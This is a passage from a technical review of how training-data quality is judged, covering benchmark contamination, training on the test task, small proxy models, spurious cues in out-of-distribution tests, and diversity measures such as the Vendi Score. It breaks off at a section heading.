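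Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, tested this while building French and English language models. They hid 35 test items among 99,965 ordinary web pages. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and ten from GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer options and the solution. Four quality filters then ranked all 100,000 documents.

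DCLM's filter ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5% of documents. If dataset makers used it to keep only the top 5% of their pages, all of these items would remain, and their share of the data would become 20 times as large. FineWeb-Edu's filter also ranked test items highly, but less consistently.

The factor of 20 is a calculation from the rankings, and Godey and colleagues did not train models to measure its effect. It also applies only when the amount of training stays the same. A model trained on as many tokens as before, drawn from a twentieth of the pages, will process a leaked question about 20 times as often. If training instead covers each remaining page once, the model will process the question only as often as it would have with the full collection. Leaked questions on real websites may also rank lower than the hidden items did, because they usually have other text around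 them.

The reference sets probably explain the rankings. DCLM's filter learned to recognise short questions with direct answers and brief explanations, and solved test items have the same form. Godey and colleagues' filter learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it did not raise the ranking of test items much.

In a small comparison, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from different datasets. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and those trained on the top tenth of pages ranked by the researchers' own filter had the strongest average results on five benchmarks. A filter can therefore raise scores without favouring test items. However, the five benchmarks did not include MMLU or GSM8K, the tests for which DCLM's filter posed the clearest risk.

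To look for leaks in real training data, they searched for MMLU questions in the data used to train two versions of OLMo, an open language model. They found exact copies of 24% of the questions in the data for OLMo-2, which included text from DCLM, and 1% in the data for the first version. Some matches were false positives, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matching questions than on the rest of MMLU. EuroLLM-9B, which had different training data, had a similar gap of 6.4 points, so the gap is not clear evidence that OLMo-2 memorised answers. The matching questions may be easier, or they may be so common on the web that most models' training data includes them.

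A similar analysis of HellaSwag gives a rough estimate of the effect. Many of its items come from the how-to website WikiHow, and the researchers found 19% of those items word for word in OLMo-2's data. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored 4.3 points higher on the items found in its data than on WikiHow items overall. For the other seven models, the difference was between 0.5 and 2.6 points. If the leak caused all of OLMo-2's extra advantage, it added less than half a point to the model's total HellaSwag score.

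#### Base models that recite test questions

Leaks can be much larger than that. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in their input.

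The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the options and the reference answer. They allowed differences in spacing and capitalization but not paraphrases. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
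| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. It often output questions in the order of the test set, and it reproduced a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. This is very strong evidence that the test questions were in its training data.

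The adjusted scores are a poor estimate of what the models can do, though, because they count every leaked question as wrong, even those a model could have solved without the leak. The adjustment lowered ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.21 to 17.21, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked. ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly and about 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, it answered about 97% of the unleaked questions correctly and about 99% of the leaked ones.

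These small gaps could mean that ERNIE is good at such questions and gained only a few points from the leak. They could also mean that the remaining questions were in its training data too, but that it did not reproduce them during the experiment. According to the paper, finding no leaked items does not prove that the training data were clean. ERNIE's true ability therefore probably lies between the two averages, and its original score cannot show where.

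The paper does not say how the questions got into the training data. A model that reproduces a test in order was probably trained on the benchmark's own file, or a copy of it, and not just on scattered questions from exam websites. A quality filter may have kept such a file, but the experiment does not show that filtering caused the leak.

### When the data resemble the test

Training data can raise a score substantially without containing any test questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, gave four language models additional training on data that increasingly resembled the tests. Many benchmarks come with separate training questions that match the test questions in style but not in content. The table shows results in percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

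| Additional training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.95 | 55.34 | 12.96 |
| MMLU's training questions | 51.61 | 49.46 | 2.43 |
| Training questions from all the benchmarks | 52.15 | 61.08 | 23.88 |
| The same questions in the tests' exact prompt format | 56.04 | 61.19 | 30.17 |
| The same, plus the test questions | 96.34 | 99.47 | 37.60 |

Training on MMLU's training questions raised the MMLU score by 8.7 points and lowered the other two scores. Matching the prompt format added another 3.9 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. Part of a gain can therefore come from familiarity with a test's format, and some researchers now correct for this. Adding the test questions had by far the largest effect on the two multiple-choice tests.

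Zhou and colleagues added the relevant questions on purpose. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, investigated whether ordinary web datasets differ in how closely they resemble benchmarks, and whether that affects scores. Their measure compares word frequencies:

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

Here Q(w) is the fraction of words in the benchmark that are w, P(w) is the same fraction for the training data, and the sum covers every distinct word in the benchmark. A word that makes up 1% of the training data contributes about 6.6 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and a word that makes up 0.1% contributes about 10 bits. A low average means the benchmark's words are common in the training data.

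The team trained models from scratch on DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and C4, an older web dataset. On each benchmark they compared, the dataset with word frequencies closer to the benchmark's produced the higher score. C4 scored highest on HellaSwag and PIQA, where its vocabulary was the closest match, even though DCLM and FineWeb-Edu have better reputations. This fits the weak HellaSwag results in *The Common Pile v0.1*.

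The three datasets differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also varied the resemblance within a single dataset. They chose seven benchmarks as targets, kept the 20% of documents that best matched the targets' word frequencies, and trained models on 70 billion tokens from those documents. For comparison, they trained other models on random documents from the same dataset. They tested both groups of models on the seven targets and on four benchmarks not used for selection. The results for FineWeb-Edu, in percent, are averages over three runs.

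| Model size | Documents | Seven target benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | Random | 59.12 | 42.60 |
| 1.34 billion | Selected | 61.85 | 43.40 |
| 3.33 billion | Random | 62.80 | 44.85 |
| 3.33 billion | Selected | 64.64 | 45.61 |

The selected documents raised the target scores by 2.7 and 1.8 points, and the other scores by 0.8 points in both cases. The 0.8-point gains are close to the variation between runs. The selection rule counted words and did not measure whether a page was accurate or well written, but someone who saw only the target scores might have concluded that it had found higher-quality text.

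A match in vocabulary isn't always a reason to discount a score, since the same words may be common in the model's intended use. The measure also ignores word order, and it did not predict scores for grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

Kim and colleagues also checked how much of the gain came from leaked questions. Selecting documents from DCLM raised the smaller model's score on the target benchmark by 4.13 points. When they removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, selected again and trained a new model, the gain was still 3.40 points. Leaked questions may account for the difference of about 0.7 points, though chance differences between training runs could explain part of it. Scores on the other benchmarks showed no consistent improvement, so most of the remaining gain probably came from the selected documents' resemblance to the target benchmark.

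Searching for runs of 13 words misses paraphrases and translations, so some leaked questions could have remained. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a broader check that Nvidia uses on the data for the later stages of training. The check first shortlists documents that are similar to a test question, and an automated judge then decides whether each one gives away the question, the answer or the method. This removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The check keeps examples that are similar to a test question only in style, so data that pass it can still resemble the tests closely.

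## Evidence that benchmark scores do track useful differences

Dataset makers who rely on benchmark scores can answer much of this criticism by saying that they define quality as usefulness for training, and that one measures it by training a model.

### Quality as usefulness for training

Liang and colleagues turn this reply into a formula. They define the score of a dataset X as

Perf(SFT(f₀, X), T),

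where f₀ is the model before training and T is a set of benchmarks. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training the model further on questions paired with good answers. Perf is the resulting model's score on T.

They used the formula to compare programs that turn textbooks and other long documents into practice questions. They trained each model on Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions and answers, with or without a program's questions on a subject such as law or medicine, then tested it on benchmarks for that subject. The extra questions often lowered the score, although one program's finance questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by nearly 20 points.

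The declines are a strong argument for downstream evaluation. A set of practice questions can be fluent and on topic and still make a model worse, and Liang and colleagues argue that measures of the text's surface quality would miss this. The models may have picked up an unhelpful style of answering rather than lost knowledge, but someone who planned to use the model as it was would still be better off without the extra questions.

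The reply has limits, because the score in the formula depends on the starting model, the training procedure and the benchmarks as well as the dataset. An insurance company that wants a model to sort claims can choose all three to match its plans and test on real claims. It then has little reason to distrust the score. The maker of a public dataset doesn't know which models people will train on it, or what for, so a good score in the maker's own tests may not carry over to those models and uses.

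Whether a result from one model, training procedure or test carries over to others is something researchers can check, and several teams have.

### Small models as a guide to large ones

Training a large model on every candidate dataset costs too much, so developers train small ones, called proxy models, and pick the dataset whose model scores best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this picks the right dataset. The researchers took 25 data recipes, including C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and many variants with different filters or mixtures. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, roughly ten times as many as the FineWeb experiments.

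The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team defined the true winner as the recipe whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average score across ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds. They then checked whether comparing the scores of smaller models would give the same winner. With 150-million-parameter models, it did in about 80% of pairs, whereas guessing would be right in 50%.

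That is a good result for so little computing. The team trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so the computing a run needs grows with the square of the model's size. A 150-million-parameter run therefore takes about 2% of the computing of a 1-billion-parameter run. Some of the wrong picks may also have been nearly as good as the right ones. For some recipes, the standard deviation of scores between 1-billion-parameter runs was up to 2 points on most tasks, so the true winner of a close pair is uncertain.

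The 80% figure is for the average over all ten benchmarks, and predictability varied widely between them. Very small models were enough to predict the winner on ARC-Easy, while doing so on HellaSwag took far more computing. SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves did better than guessing.

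Magnusson and colleagues attribute the differences to noise and spread. A benchmark is predictable when repeated runs on the same recipe give similar scores, or when different recipes give very different ones. Accuracy is a coarse measure for small models, because a correct answer counts only if the model gives it a higher probability than every alternative. The team therefore also recorded the probability that small models gave to the correct answer. With this measure, small runs could predict the better recipe on two programming tests about 80% of the time, up from little better than guessing. The measure did not help with two mathematics tests.

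Another of their measures fits less well with the idea that small models detect better data. It adds up the probabilities a model gives to all the answer options, so giving a wrong answer a higher probability can also raise the model's score. At most small sizes, either this total or the probability of the correct answer alone predicted the winner at least as well as any other measure. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text from the benchmark's subject area a model was trained on. If so, the small models are partly detecting the resemblance between data and benchmark that Kim and colleagues measured with word frequencies.

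Scores from a small model also can't predict a crossover, where one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. Mohri and colleagues found one when unfiltered web text overtook filtered text as computing power grew. Magnusson and colleagues saw the recipes' trends cross frequently, though noise makes real crossovers hard to identify. They tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none predicted better for the same computing power than ranking the recipes at one size. Their largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so the 80% may not hold for much larger ones.

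### When the learning rate reverses the order

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe at a given model size. In practice, a developer who has chosen a dataset will adjust the settings to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that datasets should therefore be compared by their best results after tuning.

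Training settings can determine which dataset scores better. Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, the original DCLM gave better results, both in predicting held-out text and on the average of five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the version with less repeated text did better on both. The results are averages over three random seeds.

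The researchers explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that most quickly reduces its error on the training data. They want to know how much the step changes the loss on a separate validation text, which is approximately

−ηa + (η²/2)c.

Here η is the learning rate, and a measures how closely the direction that suits the training data matches the direction that suits the validation text. c measures how sharply the validation loss curves upwards along the step, and so how much overshooting raises the loss. The first term is called first-order because it contains η, and the second second-order because it contains η². When η is tiny, η² is much smaller, so only the first term matters. As η grows, the second term approaches the first in size.

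Suppose, with invented numbers, that dataset A has a = 1 and c = 8, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 2.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0400 | −0.0375 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.0600 | −0.0700 | B |

Dataset A moves the model in a better direction than dataset B, but its steps overshoot more, so B gives better results once the learning rate exceeds about 0.067.

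Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger models separately for each recipe. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of the recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with a larger tuned model's ranking. With low enough rates, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. For one pair, a 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter one, it was above 0.95.

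These results are closer to those of *DataDecide* than they seem. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, picking the right winner in 80% of pairs corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8, and picking it in about 90% corresponds to 0.95. Standard settings were fairly reliable in both studies, and the low learning rate roughly halves the number of wrong picks.

The one-step formula explains why the order can reverse, but not why the order at a tiny rate should match the order after tuning. In the invented example, the two orders differ. A tiny rate would favour A, but when each dataset gets its own best learning rate, A lowers the loss by 0.0625 and B lowers it by 0.16. Real training takes many steps, so one step may be a poor guide. Wang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified network in which training adjusts only the final layer. If the network is wide enough and the rate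 low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network. For real language models, the evidence that the orders match comes from the measured correlations.

Those correlations show that small and large models agree, but not that both are being scored on the right thing. Wang and colleagues' main measure was the loss on held-out text from The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and ten of their 23 recipes were mixtures of The Pile's own parts. They describe the first-order term as a measure of how similar the training text is to the validation text, so training with a tiny learning rate ranks datasets largely by that similarity. That is useful to a developer if the validation text resembles the model's future work, but otherwise the small models' rankings will reliably favor the wrong dataset. Small and large models' rankings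 can also agree perfectly when both learn a shortcut that the benchmark rewards.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data often rise together

Better evidence against shortcut learning would be that models with high scores also do well on data from elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that they usually do. They tested more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern networks, on data from the same distribution as the training data (i.i.d.) and from different distributions (o.o.d.).

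The models fell almost exactly on a straight line when their scores on familiar data were plotted against their scores on unfamiliar (o.o.d.) data, with both scales stretched. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in o.o.d. scores. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it accounted for 98.4%, even though the o.o.d. test used images from later years and counted only the region where each model did worst. Scores were often lower on the unfamiliar data, but the models that did best on one test also did best on the other.

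This is the strongest general evidence in favour of benchmark scores. If high scores came mostly from cues that fail elsewhere, the models that scored best on familiar data should often have done badly on unfamiliar data.

Each line connects models trained on the same data, so this evidence isn't enough to justify using scores to compare datasets. Miller and colleagues varied the amount of data, and models trained on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, stayed on the line. But these subsets were random samples from one collection, so they contained the same cues in the same proportions.

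Models first trained on other data did not always follow the same line. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, training on ImageNet first did not change the line. When models trained on two datasets follow different lines, the models with the higher i.i.d. score can have the lower o.o.d. score.

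Miller and colleagues also found tests with no clear line. The best known is Camelyon17, in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

#### Cases where the line slopes down

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a downward trend within the Camelyon17 scatter. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each one many times, for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one.

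Earlier studies could easily have missed these downward trends. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the trends were no longer visible. They also found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets, to varying degrees. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reported similar results when some training labels were wrong.

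The downward trend on Camelyon17 is easy to overstate. It covers a very narrow range, because accuracy at the familiar hospitals hardly varied among normally trained models. The trend became obvious only when the team added models deliberately trained to rely on different features from one another. With those included, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones, then fell as familiar accuracy rose further. A low score on familiar data was therefore still a bad sign, but the scores could mislead someone choosing among models that were all good. Someone comparing two respectable datasets faces the same problem.

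#### Tests that cannot expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) accept the upward lines but dispute what they mean. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that spurious cues still lead to correct answers in many o.o.d. tests, so those tests can't show whether a model relies on the cues.

For example, suppose in the formula from the theory section that the intended feature is right 80% of the time on both tests, while a cue is right 95% of the time on the i.i.d. test and 90% on the o.o.d. test. As models rely more on the cue, their i.i.d. scores rise from 80% to 95% and their o.o.d. scores from 80% to 90%. The line on the plot slopes up, although the whole improvement comes from a shortcut. If the cue were right only 60% of the time on the o.o.d. test, the scores there would fall from 80% to 60%, and the line would slope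 down.

Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which an o.o.d. test reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that the upward line disappears when those conditions hold. They then audited leading o.o.d. datasets and found that most still had the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work, gives a medical example of what such tests can miss. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A test at another hospital where patients also have tubes would not expose this, and the model would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

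By this argument, an upward line is weak evidence against shortcuts. The models on the line still may not be using any, because models that simply get better at the intended task produce the same line. A cue is also not a problem if it keeps working in use, as grass does for farmers with green pastures. Developers need to ask which cues will stop working in use, and this was clear in advance for the collapsed lungs.

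#### What an average can hide

For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which o.o.d. test items each one got right. A program then searched for a large group of items on which the models with better i.i.d. scores did worse. The table shows the largest such groups, defined by a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

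| Test | Items in the full test | Largest group with a downward trend | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
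| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy was 0.86 on the full test and −0.60 on the group of 55,000, which is 77% of the patients. The signs can differ because a large gain on the other 23% can outweigh a small loss on this group. For example, if a better model gains 10 points on the 23% and loses 1 point on the 77%, its overall score rises by about 1.5 points. A correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose, so the harm to the larger group could be slight.

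Because the program searches for downward trends, it would find some by chance in almost any data. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to choose the items and another to measure the correlation. Random groups of items kept the upward trend, and the items that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the downward trends. The groups also made some medical sense. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. This doesn't prove that a shortcut is responsible, since a model might improve on some patients and get worse on others for other reasons.

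Someone comparing two chest X-ray datasets by out-of-distribution accuracy could therefore pick the one whose models do slightly worse on most patients. The small share for PACS suggests the problem is much less serious on some tests, and the team says other tests may not have it at all.

### Training on the test task

Training on similar questions can raise a benchmark score, as the experiments by Zhou and colleagues showed. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the data because the benchmark is multiple-choice. They do not consider this misconduct, whereas training on the test questions themselves is. But it makes scores hard to compare, because some models may have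 had this training and others not.

Training on the test task can look like general progress. A figure published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems plots MMLU accuracy against the computing power used in training. Newer models seem to score higher than older ones trained with the same computing power. After an adjustment for training on the test task, old and new models follow the same curve.

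Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for the difference by training every model on the same set of relevant examples before the test, which exposes all of them to the task format. This is like giving every student a practice paper when only some schools have taught the exam format.

Suitable practice material for a benchmark can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that MMLU tests general knowledge, but its practice material is mostly reading comprehension. They also prepared one model with 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

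Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It answers each one several times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often.

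With this method, the choice of the single example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1 point. Training on the benchmark's own questions could inflate the scores, so Wang and Heckel also split the questions in half, trained models on one half and tested them on the other. The models did almost equally well on both halves.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve reasoning. In published scores, the further-trained versions led by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the other versions. A dataset maker who had cited one of those gains as evidence of good training data would have lost most of that evidence.

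The gap may have closed for more than one reason. The published scores came from different papers, which may have used different prompts and scoring. The second stage also includes a lot of math practice, so it could have taught the base model some of what the improved versions had learned. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. The two-stage design partly supports this, since it gives the model at most one correct answer. But rewarding a model's most common answer can still make it more accurate if that answer is usually right.

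One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, stayed ahead of the base model after both had the same preparation. Its higher score seems to reflect a useful difference in the training data, and the matched preparation makes that easier to believe.

Whether the correction is appropriate depends on how people will use the model. Fine-tuning a model for a particular job will make it familiar with the task anyway, so someone who plans to do that can better judge which data to buy from the score after preparation. Someone who will use the model without further training benefits from the familiarity it already has, so the uncorrected score may suit them better. The difference between the two scores can be large. In Wang and Heckel's medical example, base models at first scored poorly on a test of diagnosis from patient records, but after preparation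 they scored about as well as human doctors.

Equal preparation might also reduce the advantage that a shortcut gives one dataset over another. In the theory section's formula, that advantage depends on how much more one model relies on the cue than the other. If the practice material contains the benchmark's cues, both models can learn them. Once they rely on the cues equally, the advantage is zero, although both scores remain inflated. An experiment with a planted cue, like those on coloured digits, could test this prediction.

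## Tests of direct measures of a dataset

A team that claims its dataset is diverse can measure the items directly instead of training a model. The simplest way is to count the countries represented. But most kinds of variety, such as how different the cows look, have no labels to count, so researchers have proposed formulas based on how similar the items are to one another. These formulas also need testing, because they can fail to measure the intended property, just as benchmark scores can.

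### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology. Ecologists often describe a habitat by its effective number of species. Ten equally common species count as ten, but if one species makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to one. The Vendi Score is the effective number of different items in a dataset, and nobody has to sort the items into species first. The calculation has four steps:

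1. Choose a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two unrelated ones.
2. Make a table K of the similarity between every pair of the n items, and divide each entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this table. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different species.
4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of their entropy, counting 0 log 0 as 0.

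With four pictures, the simplest cases are as follows.

| Four pictures | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

For the two pairs, the entropy is log 2, and its exponential is 2.

The score reflects both richness and evenness. Suppose the similarity of two pictures is 1 if they come from the same country and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues are then the countries' shares of the dataset. Ten thousand pictures spread evenly over 40 countries score 40. If 9,000 come from France and the rest are spread evenly over the other 39 countries, the score is about 2.0, even though the dataset still covers 40 countries.

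A simpler measure, the average dissimilarity between items, can miss duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one program among the most diverse, while the Vendi Score ranked it last. The program's molecules were dissimilar on average, but many were exact or near copies of one another.

### The choice of similarity function

Suppose someone photographs the same cow in the same field at dawn, noon, dusk and midnight. The four photographs score 1 with a function that compares species, but could score close to 4 with one that compares lighting. Both calculations are correct, but the second score is not evidence of variety among the animals.

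Friedman and Dieng found such disagreements in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. When they compared raw pixels, aquarium fish were among the most varied categories and cockroaches among the least, because cockroach pictures often have similar white backgrounds. When they used Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, to compare the pictures, the most varied categories included clocks and keyboards.

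Irrelevant variation can also raise the score. For example, a team could raise a pixel-based score for its cow pictures by using several kinds of camera, without photographing any new breeds. Friedman and Dieng note that even random noise can score highly, and they recommend pairing their measure with a separate measure of quality.

Zhao and colleagues advise calculating such scores with several representations of the data, each suited to the kind of diversity the dataset's makers have in mind. A suitable representation may not exist, though. Nguyen and Ploeger warn that embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to compare the meanings of texts, can also capture writing style. They add that similarity-based scores do not show what a dataset lacks, so it is hard to decide what to collect next.

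### Diversity measures and classifier performance

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues tested eight measures in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*. Five were for images: three versions of the Vendi Score, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is high when a network classifies each image confidently and the classes vary. FID compares the network's features for a dataset with those for a reference collection, and a lower FID means a closer match. Of the other three measures, one compared the wording of texts, one compared their meaning, and one compared metadata such as patients' age and sex.

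They first used MorphoMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a program has thinned, thickened, fractured or swollen. They built nine training sets. Five contained 60,000 digits of one kind, and four combined 60,000 plain digits with 60,000 altered ones. They trained the same type of network on each set and tested each network on 50,000 digits, split equally among the five kinds. The table shows five of the nine sets.

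| Training digits | Vendi, pixels | Vendi, edges | Vendi, Inception | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.64 | 9.70 | 5.19 | 0.992 |
| Thin | 38.23 | 9.66 | 5.45 | 0.989 |
| Thick | 13.89 | 10.20 | 5.55 | 0.989 |
| Fractured | 15.89 | 9.10 | 5.52 | 0.993 |
| Plain and swollen | 27.25 | 9.25 | 5.94 | 0.994 |

Each version of the Vendi Score ranked a different set first: thin digits for pixels, thick digits for edges, and the set of plain and swollen digits for Inception features. The relationship with AUC is harder to judge because all nine AUCs were between 0.989 and 0.994, so chance could easily change their order, and because the combined sets were twice as large as the others.

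#### Chest X-rays

In the second experiment, Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from PadChest, which one Spanish hospital took with two scanners. They trained some networks on all the training images, others on images of patients of only one sex, and others on images from only one scanner. The last column of the table gives the AUC on test images from the Philips scanner alone.

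| Training images | Positive cases | FID | Vendi, Inception | AUC, all test images | AUC, Philips images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 306 | 0.57 | 5.24 | 0.796 | 0.636 |
| Male patients | 196 | 2.86 | 5.07 | 0.813 | 0.667 |
| Female patients | 110 | 2.81 | 5.19 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| Philips scanner | 270 | 9.82 | 6.07 | 0.652 | 0.607 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 36 | 13.17 | 3.96 | 0.546 | 0.516 |

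They compared each measure's ranking of the five sets with the ranking by AUC on all test images. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The published figures give 0.4 for both the Inception Score and metadata diversity. For the Vendi Score, they give 0.3 with pixels, 0.1 with Inception features and 0 with edges. Most of the measures that need no reference collection therefore tracked performance weakly. Ranking the sets by their number of positive cases gives 0.5, higher than any of these five.

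FID had a higher correlation, 0.7, but its reference collection was the test set, so it measured how closely the training images resembled the test images, not how varied they were. The highest correlation, 0.8, was for variety of meaning in the radiologists' reports, even though all five sets had the same value on this measure to two decimal places. With only five sets, a measure unrelated to AUC would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen. Since the researchers tried eight measures, one such result isn't surprising.

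The team also interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity because manufacturers process images differently, which changes their texture. The resident used patients' sex mainly as a guide to how common a disease is, not to how it looks on an X-ray. Variety in severity mattered little to the resident, since chest X-rays often can't show small differences. FID fits the resident's view better than the other measures because it separated the single-scanner sets from the full set much more than it did the single-sex sets. But this was one interview, and other radiologists might answer differently.

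#### The scanner shortcut

A second scanner adds the kind of variety the resident described, but it also gave the networks a shortcut. In the training data, 0.63% of the Philips images showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% of the Imaging Dynamics images. Sourget and colleagues tracked the probability that each network gave to the right answer during training. For three positive test cases, all from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, the network trained on all the images gave the right answer an unusually low probability. The network trained only on Philips images did better on these cases, although it had never trained on images from that scanner.

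The test set had only 77 positive cases, and only these three came from Imaging Dynamics, so they are weak evidence on their own. The negative cases were far more numerous and also separated clearly by scanner, which strengthens the evidence for the shortcut.

The AUCs support the same conclusion. Given the numbers of test cases, ranking patients by scanner alone would produce an AUC of about 0.73. The networks trained on the three sets with images from both scanners had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.81, while those trained on images from a single scanner, which could not learn this cue, had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.55. On Philips images alone, where the cue is useless, the network trained only on Philips images did better than the one trained on female patients and almost as well as the one trained on all the images.

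The scanner cue therefore probably inflated the scores that the researchers used to judge the diversity measures. A measure that correlates weakly with those scores is a poor guide to this benchmark, but the weak correlation is not good evidence that the measure fails to capture diversity.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

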